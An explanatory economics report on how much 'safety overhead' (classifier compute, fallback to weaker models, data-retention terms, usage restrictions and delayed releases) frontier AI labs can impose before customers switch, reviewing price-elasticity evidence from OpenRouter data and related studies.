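# How Much Safety Overhead Can a Frontier AI Lab Charge Before Customers Switch?

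## What is safety overhead, and what does switching mean?

Safety overhead is the total burden that a safeguard on an AI model places on the company selling the model or the customers using it. Some of that burden is financial, because a system that screens every request for danger needs its own computers. Much of it doesn't appear on a bill, such as when a safeguard sends a biologist's harmless question to a weaker model or requires a bank to let its supplier store a month of its prompts.

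Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models, adopt many of these safeguards voluntarily, but their customers can leave. If enough customers leave over a safeguard, the lab has a reason to weaken it. Some of them may also switch to a model with no comparable safeguard, in which case the lab loses revenue without the public gaining the protection.

### Who sells AI models, and how they bill

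A company that wants AI in its own software usually reaches a model through an API, an interface that carries the software's requests to the model, and pays by use. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) describes the sellers as a supply chain. Labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train the models and sell access directly. Cloud companies (Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud) also run many of those models in their data centres and sell access to them. Smaller hosts such as Together AI and Groq run mostly open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Marketplaces sit between all these sellers and the buyer. The leading one, OpenRouter, gives a developer a single connection to hundreds of models for a fee of about 5%, which makes it easy to try a different model.

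A lab keeps control of a closed model wherever it is sold. Only companies with a contract can offer Claude, Anthropic's family of models. Under the policies in Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the safety terms on the strongest Claude models apply on every cloud that carries them. But anyone with enough chips can host an open-weight model, and in late 2025 Demirer and colleagues counted 14 open-weight models with at least ten hosts each.

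Sellers bill by the token, a piece of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. Customers pay one rate for the tokens they send in and a higher rate, five times as high for the main models at both Anthropic and OpenAI, for the tokens the model writes back. Anthropic's *Pricing* includes a worked example: a one-hour coding session with 50,000 tokens of input and 15,000 of output. At $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, the price in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, such a session costs 40 cents plus 60 cents, or $1, before a small charge for running time. Here is the same session on the models that matter most for the question of switching, at list prices from October and November 2026:

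| Model | Lab | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Sample session | Who can buy it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic | $8 | $40 | $1.00 | Approved partners |
| Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | $8 | $40 | $1.00 | Anyone |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | $8 | $40 | $1.00 | Anyone |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $4 | $20 | $0.50 | Anyone |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | $2 | $10 | $0.25 | Anyone |
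| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | $2 | $10 | $0.25 | Anyone |

Mythos and Fable launched in June 2026 as one underlying model under two names, as Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026) explains. Fable carries safeguards on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Mythos has some of them lifted, for organisations that Anthropic has vetted. Opus is the next model down, and Anthropic itself recommends starting there for most everyday coding and office work. At OpenAI, Astra is the model for the hardest projects and Sol the one for everyday work. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, pointed out that Astra's price now matches Fable's exactly. (Both labs also sell something cheaper still. OpenAI's Luna cost 10 cents per million input tokens in September 2026, an eightieth of what Astra costs.)

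List prices are a rough guide to what a finished job costs, because large customers negotiate discounts and models use different numbers of tokens for the same task. CloudZero, which sells cost-tracking software, put Fable 5.2's cost per task at roughly double that of Fable 5.1 when both run at maximum effort, although the newer model's token price is 20% lower. According to OpenAI's launch figures, reported in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), Astra beat Fable 5.2 on a test of multistep professional work at 5% of the cost, although the two models have identical token prices. OpenAI was comparing a rival's product with its own, so its figures deserve some skepticism. But even a far smaller gap would matter more to a buyer than a 10% difference in list price.

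### Five kinds of overhead

Researchers were discussing an "alignment tax" or "safety tax" before today's AI products existed. The EA Forum defines it as the additional cost of making an AI system aligned, relative to an unaligned one. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), an economics paper that takes the term from the researcher Paul Christiano, treats it as the marginal cost of deploying an aligned system instead of an equivalent unaligned one.

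Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, distinguished three kinds of alignment tax in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, an essay from the early days of ChatGPT. A safer model may perform worse, cost more to develop, or take longer to reach the market. He proposed expressing worse performance in money, as the cost of the extra computing the safer model needs to catch up. For example, if it has to write two answers every time and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. Leike thought even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can easily change API models. He offered no customer data to support this judgement. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) similarly argues that developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique when its tax is low.

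Most of that discussion concerned how labs train models. By 2026 a good part of the overhead came from measures labs put around a finished model, including contract terms and access rules, so a list of the types of overhead has to be broader than Leike's.

The most literal kind of safety overhead is the cost of extra computing. Anthropic runs classifiers, smaller automated systems that check requests and answers, to stop jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its safety rules). According to the blog post *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026), Anthropic's first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% but used a meaningful amount of computing, and a later version reduced the extra computing to about 1%. The lab pays this cost first and can recover it only through its prices. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI lists a separate charge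 for safety, though both openly charge 10% more to customers who want their data processed in a particular region.

Blocked or downgraded requests mostly burden the customer. When Fable's classifiers flag a question about cybersecurity or biology, an older Opus model usually answers instead, which is called fallback. At the June launch, Anthropic put the share of affected sessions below 5%, as Forrester reported, and admitted that the system would catch some harmless requests. But that share is an average. A marketing firm may never see a fallback, while a company that tests software for security holes may see one on exactly the work it bought Fable for. Finout notes that fallback answers are billed at the Opus rate, which at launch was half of Fable's, so the lab also gives up some revenue. OpenAI's customers face a similar burden, since the stricter cyber safeguards on GPT-6.2 may constrain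 some legitimate security testing, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026).

A usage restriction limits who may use a model, or for what. The lab loses a sale, and the excluded buyer can't use the model for what it wanted. Anthropic refused to allow the US government unrestricted lawful use of its models, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump responded by announcing that he had ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic also warned in its share prospectus that the dispute could lead other customers to delay or forgo purchases.

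Data terms are the conditions on what the lab may store. Anthropic calls its most capable models "Covered Models" and keeps their prompts and answers for at least 30 days by default. It says some misuse can be detected only across many requests. The rule burdens customers with a duty of confidentiality, many of whom had negotiated zero data retention (ZDR), a contract term under which the lab stores nothing. It also applies to customers who buy Fable through Amazon or Google. Anthropic has since offered eligible customers a temporary exemption. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) lists the retention issue among the reasons for the company's weaker third quarter.

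When a lab delays a release, it loses sales and its customers wait longer for a better model. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but gave it only to about 50 partners, for defending software. The public got a model of that class, Fable 5, in June. For those two months the lab gave up most of the revenue its best model could have earned, and ordinary customers used weaker ones. Forrester regarded the eventual release as inevitable for a lab about to sell shares.

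These forms of overhead tend to come together. A buyer of Fable 5.2 gets the classifiers, the fallback and the retention rule in one package, at a premium price, so when the buyer leaves, it can be hard to tell which of them was the reason.

### Four ways to switch

The smallest switch is to an older or cheaper model from the same lab. A law firm that can't accept 30 days of storage can drop from Fable to Opus, which isn't a Covered Model, and keep its zero data retention (ZDR) terms. Anthropic keeps the customer, at half the price per token. The public loses little protection, because Anthropic reserves the extra safeguards for the models it considers most dangerous if misused. Some evidence suggests that customers find models within a family the easiest to exchange. Demirer and colleagues found that when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, its use on OpenRouter replaced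 use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost one-for-one, with minimal effect on OpenAI's and Google's models.

When a customer moves work to a rival lab, the first lab loses all the revenue from that work. The rival's safeguards then apply instead, so whether the public is worse off depends on what the rival requires. For example, a security tester who leaves Fable for OpenAI because of Fable's fallback will be subject to OpenAI's cyber safeguards.

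When a user switches to an open-weight model, the lab again loses all its revenue from the task, but the user also leaves behind the lab's classifiers, its stored logs and its power to close an account. A company that hosts the model may run its own checks, but a user who runs it on private machines needn't run any. The people a safeguard targets have the strongest reason to switch to an open-weight model, though many ordinary businesses consider it purely to save money. Matt Rogers, chief executive of Mill, told Axios (*Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, 2026) that some open models "are as good without the price tag".

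Finally, a customer can stop using AI for the task and either give it to an employee or leave it undone. The lab loses this revenue too, but the customer doesn't move to an unguarded model.

A lab's accountants would consider losing a token to a rival as bad as losing one to an open-weight model, but its safety staff would worry far more about losing it to the open-weight model. A customer can also move only part of its work. Many businesses use models from several suppliers at once, which economists call multihoming, and they can send their security work elsewhere while keeping the rest with the lab.

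### Price elasticity and its levels

Economists measure how readily buyers leave with the price elasticity of demand:

$$\text{elasticity} = \frac{\text{percentage change in quantity bought}}{\text{percentage change in price}}$$

The result is normally negative, because people buy less of something when its price rises, but economists often drop the minus sign. A price rise reduces revenue if the number is larger than one and increases it if the number is smaller than one.

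In an invented example, Fable handles 100 million tokens a day at an average price of $10 per million. Anthropic raises the price by 10%, to $11, and Fable loses 20 million tokens a day: 12 million go to Opus at $5 per million, 5 million to rival labs, 2 million to open-weight models, and 1 million to no AI at all. Fable's elasticity is −20% divided by 10%, or −2, and its daily revenue falls 12%, from $1,000 to $880. But the tokens that went to Opus bring in $60, so Anthropic's revenue from the original 100 million tokens falls only 6%.

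That −2 is the elasticity of demand for one model. The elasticity for one lab measures how demand responds when all of the lab's prices rise together. Customers then can't avoid the increase by moving down to Opus, and if Anthropic still loses only the 8 million tokens that went elsewhere, the elasticity is about −0.8. If every supplier raises its prices by 10%, only the 1 million tokens from customers who gave up on AI disappear, so the elasticity for the whole market is −0.1. The figures differ, even though the customers and their preferences are the same, because a broader price increase leaves customers fewer ways to avoid it.

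The level of elasticity that applies to a safeguard depends on who adopts it. A lab that acts alone faces the elasticity of demand for its own products, or for one model if the safeguard covers only that model. If a rule binds every supplier, the market's elasticity applies, which is much smaller. Demirer and colleagues report an elasticity just above one, but at a narrower level than any of these. Their estimate is for the choice between hosts of the same open-weight model, where the buyer gets the same product either way.

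Elasticity also describes responses to price, and only some overhead behaves like a price. A 1% increase in computing cost is easy to convert into a price increase. A retention clause is harder to convert because its effect varies so much between customers. It may not matter to a customer with nothing confidential to send, but it rules out a purchase at any price if the customer's lawyers refuse to sign.

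## How sensitive is demand for AI models to price?

When a lab adds the computing cost of a safeguard to its prices, the elasticity of demand determines how much business it loses. A lab that doubled its prices would sell only about 3% fewer tokens at an elasticity of −0.05, but 75% fewer at −2. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 covers nearly that whole range. Almost all of it uses data from OpenRouter, because the marketplace publishes each model's price and token count.

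### Comparing different models

The lowest estimate comes from a scatter plot in *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), which shows each model's total use against the average price customers paid per million tokens, mostly with data from November 2024 to November 2025. On the nearly flat trend line, a 10% lower price goes with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use, an elasticity of −0.05 to −0.07. The authors, who work at OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, took this as a sign that closed labs have pricing power for their customers' most important work.

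Aubakirova and colleagues may be right about the pricing power, but their plot can't show it, and they acknowledge that they didn't attempt a formal causal analysis. Every point is a different model, and better models tend to have both higher prices and more users, which hides the customers that high prices drive away. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost about 55 times as much per token as IBM's small Granite 4.0 Micro, but customers used it more than 8,000 times as much.

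### Comparing hosts of the same model

To get around this problem, Demirer and colleagues compared companies that host the same open-weight model. If two hosts run identical parameters at different prices, the quality of the model can't explain why one of them gets more traffic. The data record how many tokens each host processed for each model on each day of 2025 from the spring onwards, which gives 32,539 observations. The authors fitted this equation to them:

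$$\log Q_{imt} = \beta_1 \log P_{imt} + \beta_2 \log T_{imt} + \beta_3 \log L_{imt} + \beta_4 \log C_{imt} + \gamma_{tm} + \delta_{im} + \varepsilon_{imt}$$

Q is the number of tokens that host *i* processed for model *m* on day *t*, and P is the host's price for input tokens. T is how fast the host generates text, L is how long a customer waits for the first token, and C is the longest input the host accepts. β₁ is the price elasticity because quantity and price are both in logarithms.

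The symbols γ and δ stand for fixed effects. A fixed effect is a separate constant that the regression fits for each member of a category, such as each day or each model. It absorbs everything that the observations in that category share, so that the elasticity comes only from the differences that remain. Demirer and colleagues ran three versions with progressively stricter fixed effects:

| Fixed effects | What they remove | Price elasticity | Standard error |
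|---|---|---|---|
| Day | Growth of the platform, and anything else that moves all models on a given day | −0.55 | 0.09 |
| Day and model | Also the lasting differences in quality and popularity between models | −1.08 | 0.19 |
| Each model on each day, and each host of each model | Also news that affects one model on one day, and lasting differences between its hosts | −1.11 | 0.22 |

The estimated price sensitivity doubles when the regression excludes comparisons between good and bad models. Those comparisons bias the estimate toward zero, just as they flatten the scatter plot. The strictest version, the paper's preferred one, gives nearly the same result. If one host of a DeepSeek model lowers its price by 1% relative to another host, its traffic rises by about 1.1% relative to the other's.

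With a standard error of 0.22, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.7 to −1.5, so the data don't show whether a host that raises its price gains or loses revenue. Demirer and colleagues call the estimates preliminary. The abstract of their 2026 article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, a revised version of the study, lists findings on supply, prices, turnover and differentiation but gives no elasticity.

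An elasticity of −1.1 is surprisingly small for this comparison. If the hosts sold the same thing and buyers paid attention, the cheapest host would take nearly all the traffic, and the elasticity would be very large. One explanation is that hosts sell different services built on the same model. About 14% of hosts made customers wait more than five times as long as the fastest host did. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), which measured hosted open-weight models in late 2025, similarly found large differences in speed, maximum input and error handling, while list prices were comparatively stable. The fixed effects remove the lasting differences between hosts but not the daily ones.

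Some hosts may also cut prices because falling traffic has left their chips idle. Low prices would then coincide with low use, and buyers would look less sensitive to price than they are. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't fully eliminate this effect of demand on price.

OpenRouter's software creates an error in the opposite direction. Customers can choose a host themselves or let OpenRouter choose one, partly by price. OpenRouter's page for one OpenAI model, *GPT-5.6 Terra*, describes a "Balanced" mode that weighs price and speed, as well as modes that look for the fastest or the cheapest host. When a host cuts its price, the software may send it more traffic without any customer noticing the cut. When Anthropic raises Claude's prices, no software moves a company's requests elsewhere unless the company has set that up.

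But the biggest limitation for the question of safety overhead is that all of this price variation comes from open-weight models. A closed model costs practically the same on every cloud that offers it, so it provides no price differences to study. A customer who leaves Fable also has to accept a different model, unlike one who only changes hosts. This suggests that a frontier lab's customers are less likely to leave over price than a host's, although the study doesn't measure by how much.

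### Comparing labs' product tiers

*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a New York University thesis, uses data closer to the products that labs sell. Lisk collected weekly prices and token counts for 53 open and closed models between August 2025 and February 2026. He couldn't estimate an elasticity for individual models because their prices barely changed. Only 0.02% of the price variation in his data came from price changes over time, and the rest came from fixed price differences between models.

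He therefore combined the models into 20 products, each consisting of one lab's models in one tier (flagship, balanced or value). The price of a product is the average price of its models, weighted by tokens. Such an average moves when a lab adds a model to the tier or when customers shift within it, so that changes over time account for 23% of the variation. Lisk then used a nested logit, a standard model of how buyers choose between competing products:

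$$\ln s_{jt} - \ln s_{0t} = \alpha \ln p_{jt} + \sigma \ln s_{j|g,t} + X_{jt}\beta + \delta_t + \xi_{jt}$$

The left side compares product *j*'s market share in week *t* with the share of the "outside option", meaning AI use that doesn't go through OpenRouter's 20 products. The right side includes the product's price and its share within its own group, which is either open-weight or proprietary. X contains controls such as the models' scores in a public ranking, δ accounts for whatever affects all products in the same week, and ξ is unobserved demand. The parameter σ describes how closely products in the same group compete. When σ is zero, the grouping doesn't affect where departing customers go, and the closer σ is to one, the more of them switch to another product in the same group.

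Price may respond to demand, so Lisk used instrumental variables. He predicted each product's price and group share from the number and quality of competing products, and used only those predictions in the estimate. This works if labs don't time their releases to demand that the model leaves out, which is a fairly strong assumption in this industry.

Lisk found an α of −0.211 and a σ of 0.78. In this kind of model, a very small product has an elasticity of α/(1 − σ), here about −0.96. Larger products have somewhat less elastic demand, and the average elasticity was −0.78. The same coefficients imply that if the prices of all 20 products rose by 1%, use on OpenRouter would fall by only about 0.1%. But that figure is hardly a measurement, since it follows directly from what Lisk assumed about the outside option.

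His model's main result is that a 10% rise in a proprietary product's price increases use of another proprietary product by about 1.3% on average, but use of an open-weight product by less than 0.1%. The ratio is about 15 to 1, with a confidence interval from 10 to 49. If this pattern holds more widely, a lab that charges for a safeguard loses customers mostly to other closed labs, which have their own safeguards, and loses few to open-weight models, which anyone can run without safeguards.

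Lisk trusts this pattern more than the elasticity. Nobody knows how large the outside option is, and he set it at half of the market. Setting it at a third changes the elasticity from −0.78 to −1.10 and leaves the ratio nearly unchanged. At 60%, the elasticity is −1.21 and the ratio rises above 50. At two thirds, his demand model fails and gives a positive elasticity. The ratio also depends on how Lisk chose in advance to divide the AI models. He didn't test whether, say, dividing them into flagship and cheap models would describe the competition better.

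Another reason to be wary of the −0.78 estimate is that it implies a lab could raise its prices and earn more revenue from fewer tokens, which would also cost less to produce. The lab should keep raising prices until customers become more sensitive. Lisk suggests that labs charge less than they could because they want to grow and to have customers build their software around a particular model. That is plausible for companies whose investors will fund it, but the estimate could also understate how sensitive customers are to price.

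### The GPT-5.6 discounts

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI cut some of its prices by enough that the effect on demand is visible without a regression. It had launched three GPT-5.6 models on July 9: Sol (its flagship at the time), the mid-range Terra and the cheap Luna. From July 27 to August 14, OpenRouter customers paid half price for Terra and Luna. On July 30, OpenAI also cut Luna's list price by about 80% and Terra's by 20%, as Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported, but left Sol's unchanged. From then until August 14, Luna cost OpenRouter customers about 90% less than at launch, and Terra cost them 60% less.

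OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* compares daily use during the discount with the 19 days before it. Use of Terra rose to 5.6 times its earlier level and use of Luna to 13.8 times. Sol, which had no discount, rose to 1.1 times. (The Jevons paradox in the title is the idea that making something cheaper to use can increase total spending on it.)

Converting these figures into elasticities takes some care, because percentages behave badly when changes are this large. Terra's use rose by 460% as its price fell by 60%, which gives −7.7. If the same change ran backwards, use would fall by 82% as the price rose by 150%, which gives −0.5. Logarithms give the same answer in both directions:

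$$\text{Terra: } \frac{\ln 5.6}{\ln 0.4} \approx -1.9 \qquad\qquad \text{Luna: } \frac{\ln 13.8}{\ln 0.1} \approx -1.1$$

By this calculation, customers spent about twice as much on Terra as before in spite of the discount, and roughly 40% more on Luna.

These are the only figures here that show buyers reacting to a large, visible price change, but they probably exaggerate the reaction. The models were less than three weeks old when the discount began and together accounted for 0.7% of OpenRouter's tokens, so some of the growth would have happened anyway. Sol launched on the same day and hardly grew, which reduces this concern, although some customers may have moved from Sol to the discounted Terra. A bigger concern is that the half-price offer applied to purchases through OpenRouter. A developer who already used Terra through OpenAI's own API could get the discount by moving that traffic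 to OpenRouter, which would look like new demand in OpenRouter's data even though OpenAI sold no more tokens.

Terra and Luna together gained 7.1 percentage points of OpenRouter's tokens. Other companies' models lost 5.3 points and OpenAI's own other models lost 1.9, so about three quarters of the gain came from competitors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by contrast, mostly replaced an older Claude when it was released. Competitors lost share to Terra and Luna but not necessarily customers, because total use was growing and the large labs other than Anthropic processed more tokens than before.

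The end of the discount is more relevant to safeguards, because a safeguard raises costs. On August 15 the price of both models doubled for OpenRouter's customers, though it stayed below the launch price because the list-price cuts remained. Over the next six days, only 32% of the more than 100,000 customers who had used Terra or Luna during the discount used either model. Yet the two models' combined daily tokens were 38% higher than during the discount. In a thread on X, OpenRouter attributed this mostly to "a few whales", meaning very large customers.

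A handful of growing businesses can add enough usage to outweigh the loss of tens of thousands of developers, which probably explains why total token use rose when the price doubled. Some of those developers may not have left, since an occasional user can easily go six days without needing a model. Still, a lab that tracks only total tokens could miss the loss of most of its small customers, at least for a while.

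On August 17 Sol, OpenAI's flagship, also went on sale at half price. Zheng (2026), in *GPT-5.6 Sol is 50% off on AI Gateway for the next month*, announced the same discount until September 18 on a second marketplace, run by the software company Vercel, where the price fell from $5 to $2.50 per million input tokens and from $30 to $15 per million output tokens. OpenRouter reports that use of Sol jumped immediately, but it doesn't give a multiple, and its data end on August 20. The next day OpenAI also cut Sol's list price, by 20% for input and a third for output, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026). A month-long half-price sale of a flagship model is about as good a natural experiment as this market has offered, but nobody appears to have published an elasticity estimate from it.

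OpenAI's company-wide revenue doesn't show how customers responded to its list-price cuts. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said enterprise revenue grew 32% from June to July, apparently because the company gained market share. But the cuts came on July 30, so they can't have caused much of that growth.

### Why the estimates differ

Side by side, the figures look like this:

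| Source | What the estimate compares | Elasticity | Most serious problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aubakirova and colleagues | Different models | −0.05 to −0.07 | Better models cost more and attract more use |
| Demirer and colleagues, day effects only | Open-weight models and their hosts | −0.55 | The same, to a lesser degree |
| Demirer and colleagues, strictest version | Hosts of the same open-weight model | −1.11 | No closed models |
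| Lisk | Labs' product tiers | −0.78 | Depends on an assumed market size |
| OpenRouter, Luna | One cheap model before and during a discount | about −1.1 | New model, customers moving from other channels |
| OpenRouter, Terra | One mid-range model before and during a discount | about −1.9 | New model, customers moving from other channels |

The two smallest estimates are small because the effects of price and quality weren't separated, so they shouldn't count as evidence that customers ignore price. The others range from roughly −0.8 to −1.9 and are consistent with each other because they apply to different levels of the market. Terra's estimate is for a single model, so it should be larger than Lisk's, which is for a whole tier. Luna's is harder to interpret because its price fell so much that even a large rise in demand gives a modest elasticity.

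All of these estimates also describe reactions within days or weeks. A company may need months to test a cheaper model and rewrite its software, so its eventual response to a price increase could be considerably larger. The market can change quickly even when prices don't. In Lisk's data, weekly use of OpenRouter tripled in 27 weeks while the price of a typical model stayed the same. Market shares also shifted, despite the boundary he found between open-weight and proprietary models. Open-weight models had about a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens at the end of 2025. By the summer of 2026, the Chinese ones alone had more than half, according to Asplund in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*.

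Lisk could still be right despite that shift, because his estimate concerns what customers do when a price changes and the models stay the same, whereas in 2026 the open-weight models themselves improved. But for a lab deciding whether it can afford a safeguard for the next two years, the slower shift toward improving open-weight models may matter more. A customer who wouldn't leave over a 5% price increase this month may weigh that increase when the next good open-weight model comes out.

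OpenRouter's customers are also an unusual group. Demirer and colleagues describe them as mostly app developers, disproportionately young and startup-oriented, with programming making up nearly half of recent use. Aubakirova and colleagues disagree, describing the platform as a representative view of AI use. People who choose a marketplace where changing models takes a line of code are probably more interested in price than a bank with a two-year contract. YipitData, a market research company, saw this difference in early 2026, when developers on OpenRouter were moving quickly to cheaper models while enterprises that bought through Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds still strongly preferred frontier models. The OpenRouter estimates therefore probably overstate how fast a lab's large business customers would react.

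### Closed models rarely change price

None of these studies measures how many tokens a frontier lab would lose if it alone raised the price of its best models, mainly because there are few price changes to study. In Demirer and colleagues' data, closed models changed price in 0.9% of weeks, weighted by use, compared with 10.5% for open-weight models. Most closed models kept their launch price for as long as they were on sale.

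Labs change prices when they release a new model, but the product changes too. Fable 5.2, for example, is cheaper per token than Fable 5.1 and also better, so if its use goes up, no one can tell how much of the increase the lower price caused. The real price can also change while the list price stays the same, as when a lab tightens its rate limits or renegotiates a discount. Outside researchers see few of these changes. Friar told the Goldman Sachs conference that she would like to "get us away from token-counting" and have enterprise customers pay for completed work, which would make price per token even less informative.

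When closed labs changed list prices in the summer of 2026, they cut them, and a price increase may not have the same effect in reverse. A cut attracts people who weren't using the model, while an increase has to drive away people who have already built something with it. The effect of a cut is also easier to measure when its timing is unrelated to demand. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI credited its July cuts to Sol, which had helped make the models cheaper to run. If so, the timing had little to do with demand. Axios put more emphasis on customers' growing interest in price and on pressure from cheap Chinese models. If Axios is right, demand was already shifting for other reasons when OpenAI cut prices, which makes the effect of the cut harder to isolate.

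The analyst Evans wrote in *Ways to think about token pricing* that "we don't actually know what supply, demand, marginal cost or ROI will be". That is still true of demand from frontier labs' customers. If a single elasticity is needed, about −1 is a reasonable guess for the first few months after one lab raises its prices by a few percent. It is close to the better estimates, which could be off in either direction. Demand may be less sensitive than they suggest because a lab's models are harder to replace than a host's copy of DeepSeek, or more sensitive because customers have more time to react than a daily regression captures. The evidence doesn't rule out −0.5 or −2. It is even weaker for large increases, since a customer who tolerates 5% may still start looking for alternatives at 30%.

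A planned price increase at Google may provide a better measurement. According to Willison, Google sold Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon for $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens through November 2026, and planned to double both prices on December 1. Gemini 4 Hydrogen was to stay at $1.50 and $7.50. The number of customers who move from Carbon to Hydrogen would show the elasticity for a single model, and the number who leave Google would show something close to the elasticity for a lab. But Google announced the increase in advance, so the customers who mind it most may never have started using Carbon, and the measured response could be too small.

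## How much more will buyers pay for a frontier model than for a good-enough one?

Prices rarely change, but labs sell models of very different ability at very different prices at the same time, and customers' choices between them give some idea of what the extra ability is worth. If a company pays $8 per million tokens for Fable when Opus costs $4, it must value the difference at $4 or more, assuming both models use about the same number of tokens. A company that stays with Opus values the difference at less than $4. If a safeguard on Fable burdens a customer by more than the extra ability is worth to it, the customer will switch. A company that only slightly prefers Fable will leave over a small burden, while one that can't do its work with Opus will put up with a lot.

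### Closed and open-weight models

Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models were about 90% cheaper than closed models with the same score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of eight benchmarks. Even so, open-weight models consistently accounted for less than 30% of OpenRouter's tokens in 2025.

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) studied the same marketplace from May to September 2025 and found a similar pattern. Closed models processed about 80% of the tokens and earned about 96% of the revenue, at an average price six times that of open models. In the week of September 14, Anthropic's models earned $2.7 million through OpenRouter, while those of DeepSeek, the most successful open-weight lab, earned $76,000. The price ratio is six rather than ten because Nagle and Yue compared the models people used, whether or not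 their scores were equal. On GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions, the open-weight models in use scored about 90% as high as the closed ones.

Nagle and Yue then looked for closed models that were both more expensive and worse on the benchmarks than an available open-weight model. If every customer of such a model had switched, average prices would have fallen by more than 70%. They estimate that this would have saved customers $24.8 billion across the whole market in 2025. That figure is shaky because OpenRouter handles less than 1% of the market, and different methods of scaling up its data gave results between $20 billion and $48 billion. But whatever the total, many people who could have switched by changing a line of code kept paying more for a model that scored lower.

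### Why buyers pay the higher price

The most obvious explanation is that benchmarks don't measure everything customers care about. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) argues that buyers look at the cost of a completed task, which depends on how many attempts a model needs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a closed model charges $1 per attempt at a programming task and succeeds 90% of the time, while an open-weight model charges 16 cents and succeeds 60% of the time. If tokens are the only cost, the open-weight model is cheaper, at 27 cents per finished task against $1.11. But if an engineer has to spend ten minutes, worth $10, checking each attempt, a finished task costs about $17 with the open-weight model and $12 with the closed one. Even if the open-weight model succeeded just as often, switching to it would save only about 8%, because nearly all of the cost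 is the engineer's time.

This could explain a large premium only for work that someone has to check. Benchmarks may also be getting worse at detecting such differences. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the leading models as nearly indistinguishable and the tools for evaluating them as struggling.

Inertia is a weaker explanation, at least on OpenRouter. Demirer and colleagues found that the ten most-used models in December 2025 had held only 20% of the market four months earlier, and that Anthropic, Google and xAI each led the market at some point during the year. Customers who switch so easily between closed models could have tried open-weight ones too. This reasoning doesn't extend to large companies, whose contracts and security reviews make switching harder.

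Large companies may also be paying for trust. YipitData attributed big cloud customers' preference for frontier models to reliability, performance, governance and trust in the vendor, which it thought mattered more to them than token costs. That is plausible, but YipitData inferred these reasons from the customers' purchases. Privacy can favour either kind of model, because a company can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending its data to anyone, but has to trust the host if it uses a hosted copy. Nagle and Yue also mention an aversion to foreign models, which matters because many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. They couldn't separate any of these explanations with their data.

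Chinese open-weight models later became more popular on OpenRouter. By the summer of 2026 they were much better than a year earlier, while their country of origin and low prices had not changed. This weakly suggests that quality had been holding them back among developers.

Businesses switched much less. *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*, by the corporate card and expense software company Ramp, estimates that 5.8% of American businesses that spent money on AI in June 2026 used a platform that serves open-weight models. Of those businesses, 96.4% also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. Their median spending on AI was $248 per employee that month, up 21% from May and about 23 times the median for all businesses that bought AI. Nearly all of these firms used open-weight models for some tasks and kept paying the premium for frontier models on others.

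A lab with expensive safeguards can keep charging a premium after it loses its lead in quality if buyers are paying for trust, but not if they are paying for quality. Some customers may even consider the safeguards part of what they are buying.

### Which tasks need the best model

Demirer and colleagues found that nine tenths of tokens went to models that scored well below the best available on the Intelligence Index. This was true both on OpenRouter and among Microsoft Azure's business customers, who are probably more established companies than OpenRouter's users.

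Tunguz (2026), an investor, made a similar calculation in August and found that 84% of OpenRouter's tokens went to models that weren't state of the art. The six models that processed most of those tokens delivered about 77% of frontier performance at 2.5% of Fable 5's price. Fable 5 customers therefore paid 40 times as much per token for roughly 30% more measured performance. A 30% higher benchmark score doesn't necessarily make a model 30% more useful, but the difference evidently wasn't worth the price for most of the work on OpenRouter.

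Programming is the main exception. Demirer and colleagues found that programmers use models close to the frontier, while people who want translation or role-play mostly use considerably weaker ones. As in the example of the engineer's time, a subtle bug can cost far more than the tokens that produced it, and a better model may finish a job that a weaker one can't. A cheap model can translate a product description well enough that few buyers would pay for a better translation.

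Tunguz names software architecture and security design as areas where frontier models still have an advantage. Fable's classifiers intervene most in security, so they disrupt the work of some of the customers with the best reason to pay for a frontier model.

Spending by department shows how much the premium depends on programmers. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reported that in October 2026, engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Customer support's share had grown from 0.8% in June to 13.3%, and Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, considers support a good candidate for cheaper, faster models. If most of the growth in AI spending comes from work like that, the premium will apply to a shrinking share of the market, even if programmers remain willing to pay it.

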